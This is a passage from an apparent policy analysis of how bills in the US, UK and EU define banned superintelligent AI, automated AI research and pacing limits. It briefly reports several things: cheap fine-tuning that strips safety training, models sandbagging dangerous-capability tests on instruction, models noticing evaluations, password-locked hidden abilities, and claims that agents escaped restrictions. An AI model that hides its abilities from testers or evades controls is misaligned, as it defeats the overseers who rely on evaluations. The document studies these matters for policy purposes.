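| Modifying its own functions | A spam filter that keeps learning from its users' reports |
| Subverting shutdown commands | Server software that restarts itself after someone stops it |

A court would probably not apply the ban to a poker program that bluffs. It could hold that a trait counts only if it "could lead to" superintelligence, as the bill's general definition requires, and that a poker program's bluffing could not. The bill's list of traits was meant to spare the court arguments over that question. Under this reading, however, the prosecution would have to prove that the trait in the particular system could lead to superintelligence, which AI researchers disagree about.

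The traits also reflect different worries. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) connects the American and British bills to fears of powerful systems escaping human control. Resisting shutdown is part of that fear. Weapons uplift mostly concerns what a person might do with an obedient system, and a model could be very good at chemistry without being a step towards superintelligence. A legislature may well want to ban both, but it would define them better separately.

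### Three systems under the American wording

The first example is a current frontier model that its developer uses to speed up AI research. Whether it beats humans in most domains is arguable and depends on which humans it is compared with. It is much more likely to have the first precursor trait. Reason cites an estimate by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to using AI in research and development. Lawyers could argue over whether that is "greatly" accelerating research, and over whether "automate" means the whole process or any step of it. The company would have to make these arguments after its staff had been charged.

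A system that beats humans only in one field, such as chess, is clearly outside the first definition of superintelligence, which requires outperforming people in most domains. But the precursor list doesn't require generality, so whether it covers a narrow system depends on the field. In 2022 a small drug-discovery company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, experimented with setting its molecule generator to favor toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours the program generated 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The program was far too narrow to disempower humanity, but "uplift" for chemical weapons describes it fairly well.

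Hawley's earlier testing bill in the U.S. Senate avoids this problem. To count as superintelligence under its definition, a system must operate independently for long periods, match or exceed human performance across most domains, and have the potential to change its own functions in ways that escape human control. A narrow system fails the second requirement. But a company could stay legal by leaving out any one feature, for instance by building a superhuman system that works only in short sessions.

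The third system is an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and alter. Under the summary's wording, a model already counts as superintelligent if someone can easily modify it to become so. This clause is useful because, if the law covered only a model's behavior on release, a developer could comply by training the model to refuse requests while leaving the underlying ability intact. Others could then remove that training. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed most of the safety training from a Meta model for less than $200, using a single graphics chip.

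However, "easily" depends on who modifies the model. A change that is easy for a laboratory with 10,000 chips may be impossible for a hobbyist. Ease also depends on the date, because a new method for improving models could suddenly make thousands of lawfully downloaded copies illegal. Requiring proof of recklessness would protect the owners only until they heard about the method.

It would help if the statute set a number, for example by covering any modification that uses less than 1% of the original training compute. The European Commission already uses a ratio of this kind to decide when a firm that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties. Its guidelines set the threshold at one third of the original training compute.

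### Whether the ban covers today's models

Reason's objection that the bill would outlaw AI already in use has support beyond the sponsors' remark about automating research. The same press release also credits today's models with hacking into computers. An earlier release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. It also describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to break the restrictions on them. If those accounts are right, the bill would make it illegal to possess the systems involved from the day it took effect.

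The best reply is that the sponsors want a broad ban in place while an agency works out the details. Sanders said of the race to build these systems, "You hit the brakes." On this view, it is better to ban too much for a year or two than too little, because companies can resume harmless work later, but the harm from too narrow a ban may be permanent. The sponsors also argue that the companies themselves have promised to stop. Their September release quotes OpenAI's statement that it would "halt further development" if its systems outgrew its ability to operate them safely, and similar commitments from Meta and Anthropic. Casar told reporters that other industries do not rely on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk.

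This is a much better defense of the pause than of the precursor list. The pause covers development above a compute threshold and ends when the department is ready. The precursor ban also covers possession and deployment and, as Reason describes it, has no similar end. Casar also said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But read literally, the list would ban many products that the pause does not affect. It would also leave few advanced systems that the department could lawfully charter, since any model worth chartering is likely to be good at programming and therefore at AI research.

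The summary has the agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors may expect companies to repair their models and keep them. This is plausible for some traits, but probably not for skill at AI research, which is largely ordinary programming and mathematics. Removing that skill would remove much of what customers pay for. A clearer bill would require companies to report and fix any system with a listed trait, and reserve prison for people who carry on without doing so.

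Some employees at the companies support the bill anyway. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he wasn't speaking for his employer. Both endorse the aim of stopping superintelligence, but neither discusses the definition in the quoted remarks. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that getting this right needs a more measured approach.

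### The UK bill's test of power over the state

The definition in Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted, depends on whether a system could defeat or get around the British state, rather than on how it compares with human intelligence. This works well for narrow systems. The definition excludes a chess program, however well it plays, but might include a hacking program that could shut down police communications, even if it could do nothing else. It is also a more direct description of what people fear than a count of tasks is.

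Before an AI system is built, it is hard to show that it could defeat an army. Weapons engineers can sometimes show what a weapon will do before building it. The physicists who designed the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima did not test a complete one first, because their calculations gave them enough confidence that it would explode. AI researchers have no comparable theory. They can predict fairly well how the error in a model's text prediction will fall as training grows, but it is much harder to predict which practical skills the model will gain, and harder still to predict whether those skills would let it defeat an army.

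Officials could partly test whether a finished system meets the definition, for instance by letting it attack a copy of a government network. But the definition depends on the system's power relative to the government's, so if the army improves its defenses, the same model may fall outside it, and if the police come to rely on AI for their daily work, a weaker model may fall inside it. The prosecution would also have to show a jury how the system could get around the armed forces, which means describing weaknesses that the government wants to keep secret. A court can hear such evidence in private, but an AI company can't consult it in advance to check whether its system is banned.

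The UK drafters seem to have seen the problem, because the draft presumes a substantial risk as soon as someone's work has produced a "material improvement" in one of the listed skills, even if no one has yet built a superintelligence. Whether the presumption applies to the frontier model that speeds up research depends on what the improvement is measured against. If the baseline is the developer's own previous model, nearly every new release would qualify, but if it is the best model in the world, a company could catch up with the leader without facing the presumption. The open-weight model raises the same problem indirectly, since a developer who publishes the files may help someone else make the improvement.

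Both bills define superintelligence in a way that nobody could test in advance, and both list present-day abilities that would decide most actual cases. The UK list leaves more to experts and ministers, who could set the comparison by regulation. The American bill sets out the traits in its text, so fixing a bad one would take another Act of Congress, unless the department has power to narrow it.

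### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has the main example of an enacted AI ban. Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits eight practices, which *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* summarizes:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques that cause harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or economic situation
- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment
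- predicting crimes from profiling or personality alone
- building face databases by untargeted scraping
- recognizing emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by sensitive traits using biometric data
- real-time biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions

These are mostly uses in particular settings. The same software for reading faces can be illegal in an office and legal in a hospital. An inspector can find out where a company has installed it and what it does with the results without knowing how the model works. That is a large advantage over a ban on abilities, which a system has wherever it is used.

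Even so, the wording needed a lot of explanation. Two days after the prohibitions began to apply in February 2025, the European Commission published about 140 pages of guidelines on Article 5, more than 17 for each prohibited practice. Much of that length is examples of borderline cases. For instance, the law prohibits a call center from tracking its employees' anger through their voices, but not its customers' anger. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a company that follows them could still lose in court.

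In 2026 the EU agreed to add another prohibition, on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Around the start of that year, users of the chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of pictures of real people undressed. Legislators could see the harm and describe it in ordinary language without knowing anything about how AI is trained. General-purpose image software was harder to deal with, because it can make such pictures although its developer sells it for something else. This was a small version of the American problem, since a rule about purpose would allow that software and a rule about ability would ban nearly all of it.

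The lawyer's essay presents Article 5 as a warning, partly because companies may still build the systems in-house and partly because the penalties are mostly fines, which large companies may treat as a cost of doing business. The argument about fines is less convincing, because the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, and few companies could pay that routinely.

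### What a capability evaluation can prove

A ban based on a system's abilities requires someone to test for them. In a capability evaluation, testers give a model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and record how often it succeeds. A success is good evidence of the ability. If investigators can repeat the success in front of the defense's experts, the model plainly has the ability, no matter how many other attempts failed.

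A model's failure on a test is much weaker evidence than a success, because the testers may have used the model badly. In 2024 Meta published a set of tests on finding and exploiting software flaws, and the models it tried scored at most 0.05 out of 1 on one group of them. *Project Naptime* (2024) reports a score of 1.00 on the same group after researchers at Google's Project Zero gave similar models a debugger, a code browser and several attempts. An official relying on Meta's result would have certified that an ability was missing when the models only needed better tools.

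Chance also limits what failures can show. Suppose a model fails a task n times in a row, and the attempts are independent. The highest success rate that still fits this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is roughly

p = 3 / n

If a system fails a task in all 100 test attempts, its true success rate could still be 3%. Lowering that upper limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failures without a success. Even a one-in-1,000 rate may not be reassuring, since a user who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

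The formula assumes that the model performs as well in the test as it would elsewhere, which has become doubtful. Advanced models sometimes write, while working through a task, that they may be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Such remarks don't show that the models act on the suspicion, but models can underperform selectively. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the models did so while maintaining their scores on general tests.

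Test awareness affects some of the banned traits more than others. For a skill such as hacking, testers have a partial remedy. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore it. Outsiders need deep access to the model to do this, so they depend on the company to grant it or on a law that requires the company to do so. Deceiving humans and resisting shutdown are partly a matter of how the model tends to behave. If it picks up signs that it is being tested, its good behavior gives a court little evidence of what it would do in ordinary use.

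Evaluations are good at proving that a model has an ability but bad at proving that it lacks one. This matters less in a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove that the ability is present, than it does for a regulator who must approve a model for release or a developer who wants to know that a project is lawful. The developer can also test a model only after training it, and by then it has already developed and possessed the model. Testing at intervals during training would help if the law let a company stop and report at a level safely below the banned one.

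Judges would also ask whether the evaluation method is reliable, as American federal courts require of expert evidence. They consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it gives wrong results and whether specialists accept it. A test in which a model breaks into a practice network should meet this standard. Weapons uplift is harder to show, because that requires a trial comparing people who have the model with people who don't, and the result changes as other tools improve. No existing evaluation could show that a trait "could lead to" superintelligence.

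### Precursors or outcomes

The lawyer's essay proposes that legislators ban measurable steps towards a catastrophe instead of defining the ban by the catastrophe itself. Its illustrative examples are autonomous replication (a system copying itself to new machines without help), the large-scale acquisition of resources, and systematic deception. The lawyer warns that if specialists don't define these steps, policymakers will fall back on compute thresholds, and company lawyers will find a way around them. The lawyer also expects few states to agree to a complete halt, so a ban has to be precise enough to let useful work continue.

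The case for acting on precursors is sound, since a ban on extinction-causing AI needs some way to apply before the harm occurs, but the essay's legal models are less helpful than they look. It cites the EU's data protection law, under which a company can be fined for poor security before any breach, but that law requires "appropriate" security, which is a standard rather than a precise threshold. It also cites European product liability law, which generally exempts a manufacturer if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. American export-control law imposes civil penalties regardless of intent, but prison requires a willful violation. These laws attach strict liability only to mild penalties and require a guilty mind for serious ones. A ban that carries 20 years in prison would depart from that pattern if it followed the essay's call for strict liability.

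The Sanders–Casar bill follows the essay's advice to ban precursors, including deception, but it is still vague and too broad. Abilities have no standard unit of measurement, so a drafter has to specify which behavior is banned. "Deceiving humans", for example, could mean telling one lie in a game or concealing something from an employer for a month.

Some people think this degree of precision is unnecessary. Laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy notes in a point relayed by *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition on the campaign site Resistbot. He adds that proof of superintelligence may come too late to act on. Relying on expert interpretation works well for licensing, where an applicant can ask the expert first. It works less well for a criminal ban, unless the law offers a similar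 way to get an answer before the work starts.

Autonomous replication comes closest to meeting the essay's criteria. A statute or regulation could set a test of whether a model, given a copy of its own files and a small budget, can set up a working copy on a rented server without human help in at least five of 100 attempts. A company could run that test itself, and a court could understand the result. The likely weakness is that companies would train their models to fail it. Keeping the exact test secret would make this harder but would also leave honest companies unsure whether they were complying. Driving examiners manage a similar problem by publishing the maneuvers and the pass mark but choosing the route on the day. An AI test could work the same way, as long as someone kept writing new versions of the tasks.

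## Bans on automated AI research and limits on the pace of progress

A legislature can ban a way of working instead of a finished product. American road-safety law forbids trucks with faulty brakes, and it also forbids truck drivers from driving more than 11 hours between ten-hour rests. An inspector can check the driving time from an electronic log without having to decide whether the driver is tired. A similar rule for AI would limit how a company uses its models to build the next ones, regardless of what those models can do.

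Supporters of such a rule most want to stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. They fear that new models could arrive faster than people can understand them. The Sanders–Casar bill bans models that can automate AI research, which probably includes models already in ordinary use. A ban on the process itself would let a company keep selling such a model but stop the company from using it for its own research.

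### What counts as recursive self-improvement

People use "automated AI research" to describe very different amounts of automation. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law describes it as AI development "itself accelerated by AI" (annotated in Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). By that definition, it began years ago, when engineers started using AI to write code, even though engineers still decide what to build and test the code.

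Supervised experiments are more automated. A researcher asks a model which mix of training text works best, and the model writes the code, starts dozens of small training runs and reports the results the next morning. A person still chooses the question and decides what to do with the answer. With full automation, models also choose the questions and decide which results go into the next model. People may still own the company and read a weekly summary, but they have no meaningful part in the research.

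Most proposed bans target full automation, but a company moves from supervised to unsupervised research gradually. Suppose AI agents propose 400 experiments a day and one researcher has to approve them all. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 72 seconds for each. The company's records would show a human approval for every experiment, though the researcher would have understood few of them.

European data protection law has a similar problem. It restricts important decisions about people that are based "solely" on automated processing, and regulators have advised that token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score could itself be such a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. The ruling came five years after the law began to apply and concerned a single score for a single loan, whereas research involves thousands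 of small decisions.

An inspector needs something that leaves a record. A statute could use any of these:

| Possible line | What an inspector would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | The company's code archive | Engineers can direct research closely while AI writes all the code |
| Human approval of every experiment | Approval records | Approval can become a formality |
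| Share of experiments that nobody reviews | Logs of who opened the results | Opening a file isn't the same as understanding it |
| Share of computing power that goes to AI research | Records of chip use | Companies can dispute what counts as research |
| Days between finishing a model and using it for AI research | Dated copies of the model and logs of its use | The company can use another model in the meantime |

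Waiting periods and limits on computing shares are the easiest rules to check, because neither depends on how much attention a person paid. But they only slow research down and don't ensure that anyone understands it.

### Bills that measure and bills that limit

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take pacing to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability is built. The tools the signatories wanted didn't yet exist, so legislators couldn't simply enact the request. Four months later, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still thought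 nobody knew what pacing would involve, and warned that policymakers would choose a flawed version unless someone worked out a better one.

Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan responded to the statement with the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would measure automated research without limiting it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's body for testing and measuring AI, would do this work. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, CAISI would track how well AI systems do AI research on their own, and federal tests of new models would have to cover that ability. Evaluators could also request companies' internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completed without human review, which a ban on unsupervised research would need. However,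 the power to request these figures is tied to testing agreements between companies and the government, so a company that signs no agreement may not have to provide anything.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would let CAISI require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" of their frontier models, or limits on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) conclude in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the clause would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

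Some of these powers would be much easier to use than others. An inspector can check a limit on inputs, such as the number of chips a company uses for research. A limit on the growth of capabilities needs an agreed scale for capability, and an oversight requirement needs a definition of "meaningful". The clause leaves both to CAISI and perhaps partly to the companies, since the quoted wording has them specify the bounds they must obey. The law therefore works only if someone other than the legislators can write these definitions.

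The sponsors plan civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). This makes prohibited activities easier to define, because courts tolerate looser wording in civil laws. A bigger problem is that most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months. If models improve at twice their earlier rate throughout that period, they would make as much progress as they previously would have in about three years.

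Casar's "skinny bill" would address only recursive self-improvement. It might be easier to pass than the long bill he wrote with Sanders, but its effect would depend entirely on how it defined that term. If he used OpenAI's wording, the bill would outlaw coding assistants. If he banned only research with no human involvement, a company could comply by keeping one person to approve 400 experiments a day. A short bill could still work if it banned something more mundane, such as using a new model for AI research in its first 60 days.

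### Waiting periods and limits on research computing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a similar rule. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among its five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily started with 14 days. That is short, but a company that already follows such a rule will find it harder to argue that a longer one is unworkable.

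California's SB 27 would impose a waiting period after a large developer last changes a frontier model's parameters. During that period, the developer could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate frontier AI research. The bill would also cap the share of a developer's computing power that goes to such research. Both rules would start on 1 April 2027, but the bill doesn't yet specify the length of the waiting period or the size of the cap. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways.

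Lifland and colleagues point out a serious gap in both rules, which don't cover models trained with 10^25 operations or fewer. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model below that line may be better than a large model several months old, so a company could do its research with the smaller one. A startup could also use the newest models without waiting, and its results might reach the large developer.

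The cap on computing also lets each developer choose how to measure its own operations, so a developer could understate its research. Suppose a company has 50,000 older chips and 50,000 newer ones. Both types do 16-bit arithmetic equally fast, but only the newer chips can do 8-bit arithmetic four times as fast. The company does its research on the newer chips at 8 bits and serves customers on the older ones. Using 16-bit speeds, it could report that research takes half of its computing power, even though research accounts for four fifths of the operations. Independent checks of these reports would begin only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap.

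Legislators could fix most of this by including small models, prescribing one way of counting and moving the checks forward. None of these changes requires secret knowledge, though choosing the right length for the wait might. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill but says he wouldn't have supported one like it a year earlier, because he feared the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

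### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Enforcing a limit on capability growth requires measuring that growth, and enforcing a limit on automation requires working out how much of the growth is due to AI. METR tried to do both at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

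METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, based mainly on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as it had earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

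METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% estimate is therefore much less certain than the acceleration.

The public also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models, and much of its evidence came from tasks with clear right answers, which a lot of research doesn't have.

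A dispute over how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research shows how hard it would be to use such figures in a criminal law. In August, Anthropic told the public that the speedup was less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less sure in an unpublished version of its report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

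Suppose Congress had banned any research that AI speeds up by a factor of two or more. Anthropic's lawyers could have cited figures of 1.97 or 1.4, and a prosecutor could have cited the top of METR's range, but neither side could have proved its case beyond reasonable doubt. The same figures would be good enough for a regulator deciding where to send inspectors.

Simpler measures, such as staff surveys and counts of lines of code, are worse. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in May, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. People are also bad at judging their own speed. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Counting lines of code can mislead too, because coding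 is only part of a researcher's work. In a discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa, one commenter gives the example of a researcher who spends half their time coding. If the other half is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can at most double the output.

Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, concluded in June 2026 that the field had no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and that a duty to monitor it couldn't bind anyone until there was one. That now looks slightly too strong, since a small team with good access produced a usable range in eleven weeks. However, it did so at one company, with that company's data and index, and other evaluators haven't adopted its method as a standard. Khan also notes that OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI develop the missing methods together with the companies it measures. The task may also be getting harder, since Kinniment,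 Shetty and colleagues (2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) report rapid gains in these capabilities, based on METR's tests of publicly available models.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is much easier to calculate. Companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a set milestone.

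For a text of n tokens, where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next,

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the right words in a three-word text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, which is the model's perplexity. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equal to that of a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

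OpenAI published these figures for 13 of its models, all measured on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A developer whose best model is at 0.876 would reach a hypothetical limit of 0.85 in fourteen months at the old rate and two months at the new one, so a regulator would have to recognize the change within weeks.

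Perplexity has two advantages for a legislator. It falls when training methods improve, so a limit on it wouldn't go out of date the way a compute threshold does. Developers can also forecast it before a training run, so they could know in advance whether a planned model would be legal, which capability tests don't allow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one measure among others.

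Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and three objections. The most serious is that researchers measure the loss after the first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect anything that reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while its o3 model had a loss of about 0.902 and scored 149. A legal limit of 0.89 would therefore have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

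Kaplan also objects that companies could manipulate the figure. Since the rule would forbid a loss below a certain level, a company would want its model to look worse than it is. It could divide the test text into fewer, longer tokens, which would raise the average loss per token. If the model's total loss over a passage is 120, the average is 1.0 with 120 tokens but 1.2 with 100. A statute could prevent this by requiring an average per character. It would be harder to stop a company from training on less text of the kind in the test, such as computer code, and teaching the model to program later through reinforcement learning.

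His remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan would combine several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about but much harder to measure than perplexity. METR's analyses of the growth in capability ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and that range doesn't account for the further question of how much of the growth AI caused. A regulator could use perplexity as one warning sign among several, but it shouldn't be the only test of whether a model is legal.

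### A treaty that restricts research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose restricting research directly in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could cause human extinction. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit would have prohibited the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

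The treaty would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, such as a more efficient way to train large models. The same ban would cover research that makes the agreement harder to verify, such as a method for training large models across thousands of home computers, which inspectors couldn't find.

The compute cap needs this support because, if efficiency kept rising sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the cap in just over two and a half years.

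A technical body would coordinate the restrictions, so it would presumably keep the list of forbidden research. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would sit above it. The technical body could add a new method to the list within weeks, far faster than a legislature could. But scientists in other countries could then be prosecuted under a list that their own parliaments don't control. Fair notice also requires the body to publish the list, and a detailed list of the most promising methods would guide anyone who meant to break the rules.

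Inspectors can track chips because they are expensive and few companies make them. Ideas are much harder to trace, so the proposal relies on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. These could work at a large company, where dozens of people know about a project, but they are far less likely to catch two mathematicians working with pen and paper.

Objections about free inquiry are strongest for that sort of work. In a 2000 case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. American courts would probably accept limits on large experiments more readily than limits on publishing ideas. But in 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. A court might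 therefore accept some censorship to prevent a catastrophe, but it might not work for long.

Forbidden research is also hard to distinguish from ordinary research. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, partly to make AI safer. The technique then helped turn text predictors into commercial chatbots and sped up the whole industry. An official reviewing that work in 2017 could reasonably have approved it as safety research or banned it as a step towards more capable AI.

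Biologists have had a similar argument. In 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make certain viruses more dangerous, and within about two months it exempted some of the projects it had stopped. That pause covered a few viruses and a small number of laboratories. "Research that advances towards superintelligence" is a much broader category, and it has the same weakness as the phrase "could lead to" in the Sanders–Casar bill.

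The stated aim is to keep the restrictions narrow. One way to do that would be to apply the research ban only to organizations with many AI chips. Most university mathematicians and small software firms could then ignore it. If Davidson is right that many improvements help more at larger scales, the ban would still cover much of the research that matters. It would not cover the discovery of a low-compute method on a small machine, but large developers would be breaking the law if they tried to develop that method further.

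## How much of the needed knowledge sits inside private companies

When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company kept most of the best evidence out of the published report. That evidence would have been useful to anyone drafting a ban on automated research. People who doubt that legislators can define prohibited AI activities assume this is typical, because they think a good definition requires frontier expertise that is mostly held by private companies. Whether they are right depends on which knowledge a drafter needs.

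### Four kinds of know-how

Some of the knowledge behind frontier models is published science. Anyone can look up the formula for estimating the number of operations in a training run, or the design of the transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models.

Engineering practice is harder to pass on. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, and found that none succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Large training runs call for similar skills, such as noticing early that a run is going wrong. Engineers can write some of this down. In 2022, for example, Meta published the logbook of a roughly two-month run in which hardware failures forced its staff to restart by hand at least 35 times.

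Companies also hold test results on unreleased models and plans for their next training runs. This knowledge is more information than skill, and an executive could summarize the main points on one page.

| Kind of know-how | Example | Who has it | When a drafter needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published science | How to estimate training compute | Anyone | For almost any technical definition |
| Unwritten engineering practice | How to get the same ability from a smaller run | Engineers at the companies, and some who have left | To predict how a company would get around a rule |
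| Test results on unreleased models | How often the newest model can break into a practice network | The company and any testers it lets in | To know what a ban on abilities would cover on its first day |
| Plans for the next training run | Its size and starting date | Executives and some staff | To choose a threshold that still makes sense when the law takes effect |

### Who builds the models

Industry built 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, universities built one, and companies and universities together built five, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. The data come from Epoch AI, a research group that selects notable models by hand for reasons such as record performance, historical importance or many citations. The list is a good guide to who builds the strongest models, but it misses people who contribute only ideas, such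 as a university team that invents a training method without building a large model.

In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. They also found that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. An earlier study by Ahmed and Wahed, *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), found that firms' share of deep-learning papers at the main conferences was growing, especially after 2012. Since 2023 industry's share of the largest models has had little room to grow, but a smaller share of new AI PhDs now goes into industry, and companies have become more secretive.

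Much of the companies' lead comes from computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that companies owned less than 40% of the computing power of AI supercomputers in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. Epoch AI finds that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These figures measure ownership, and a university with enough money can rent chips from a cloud company.

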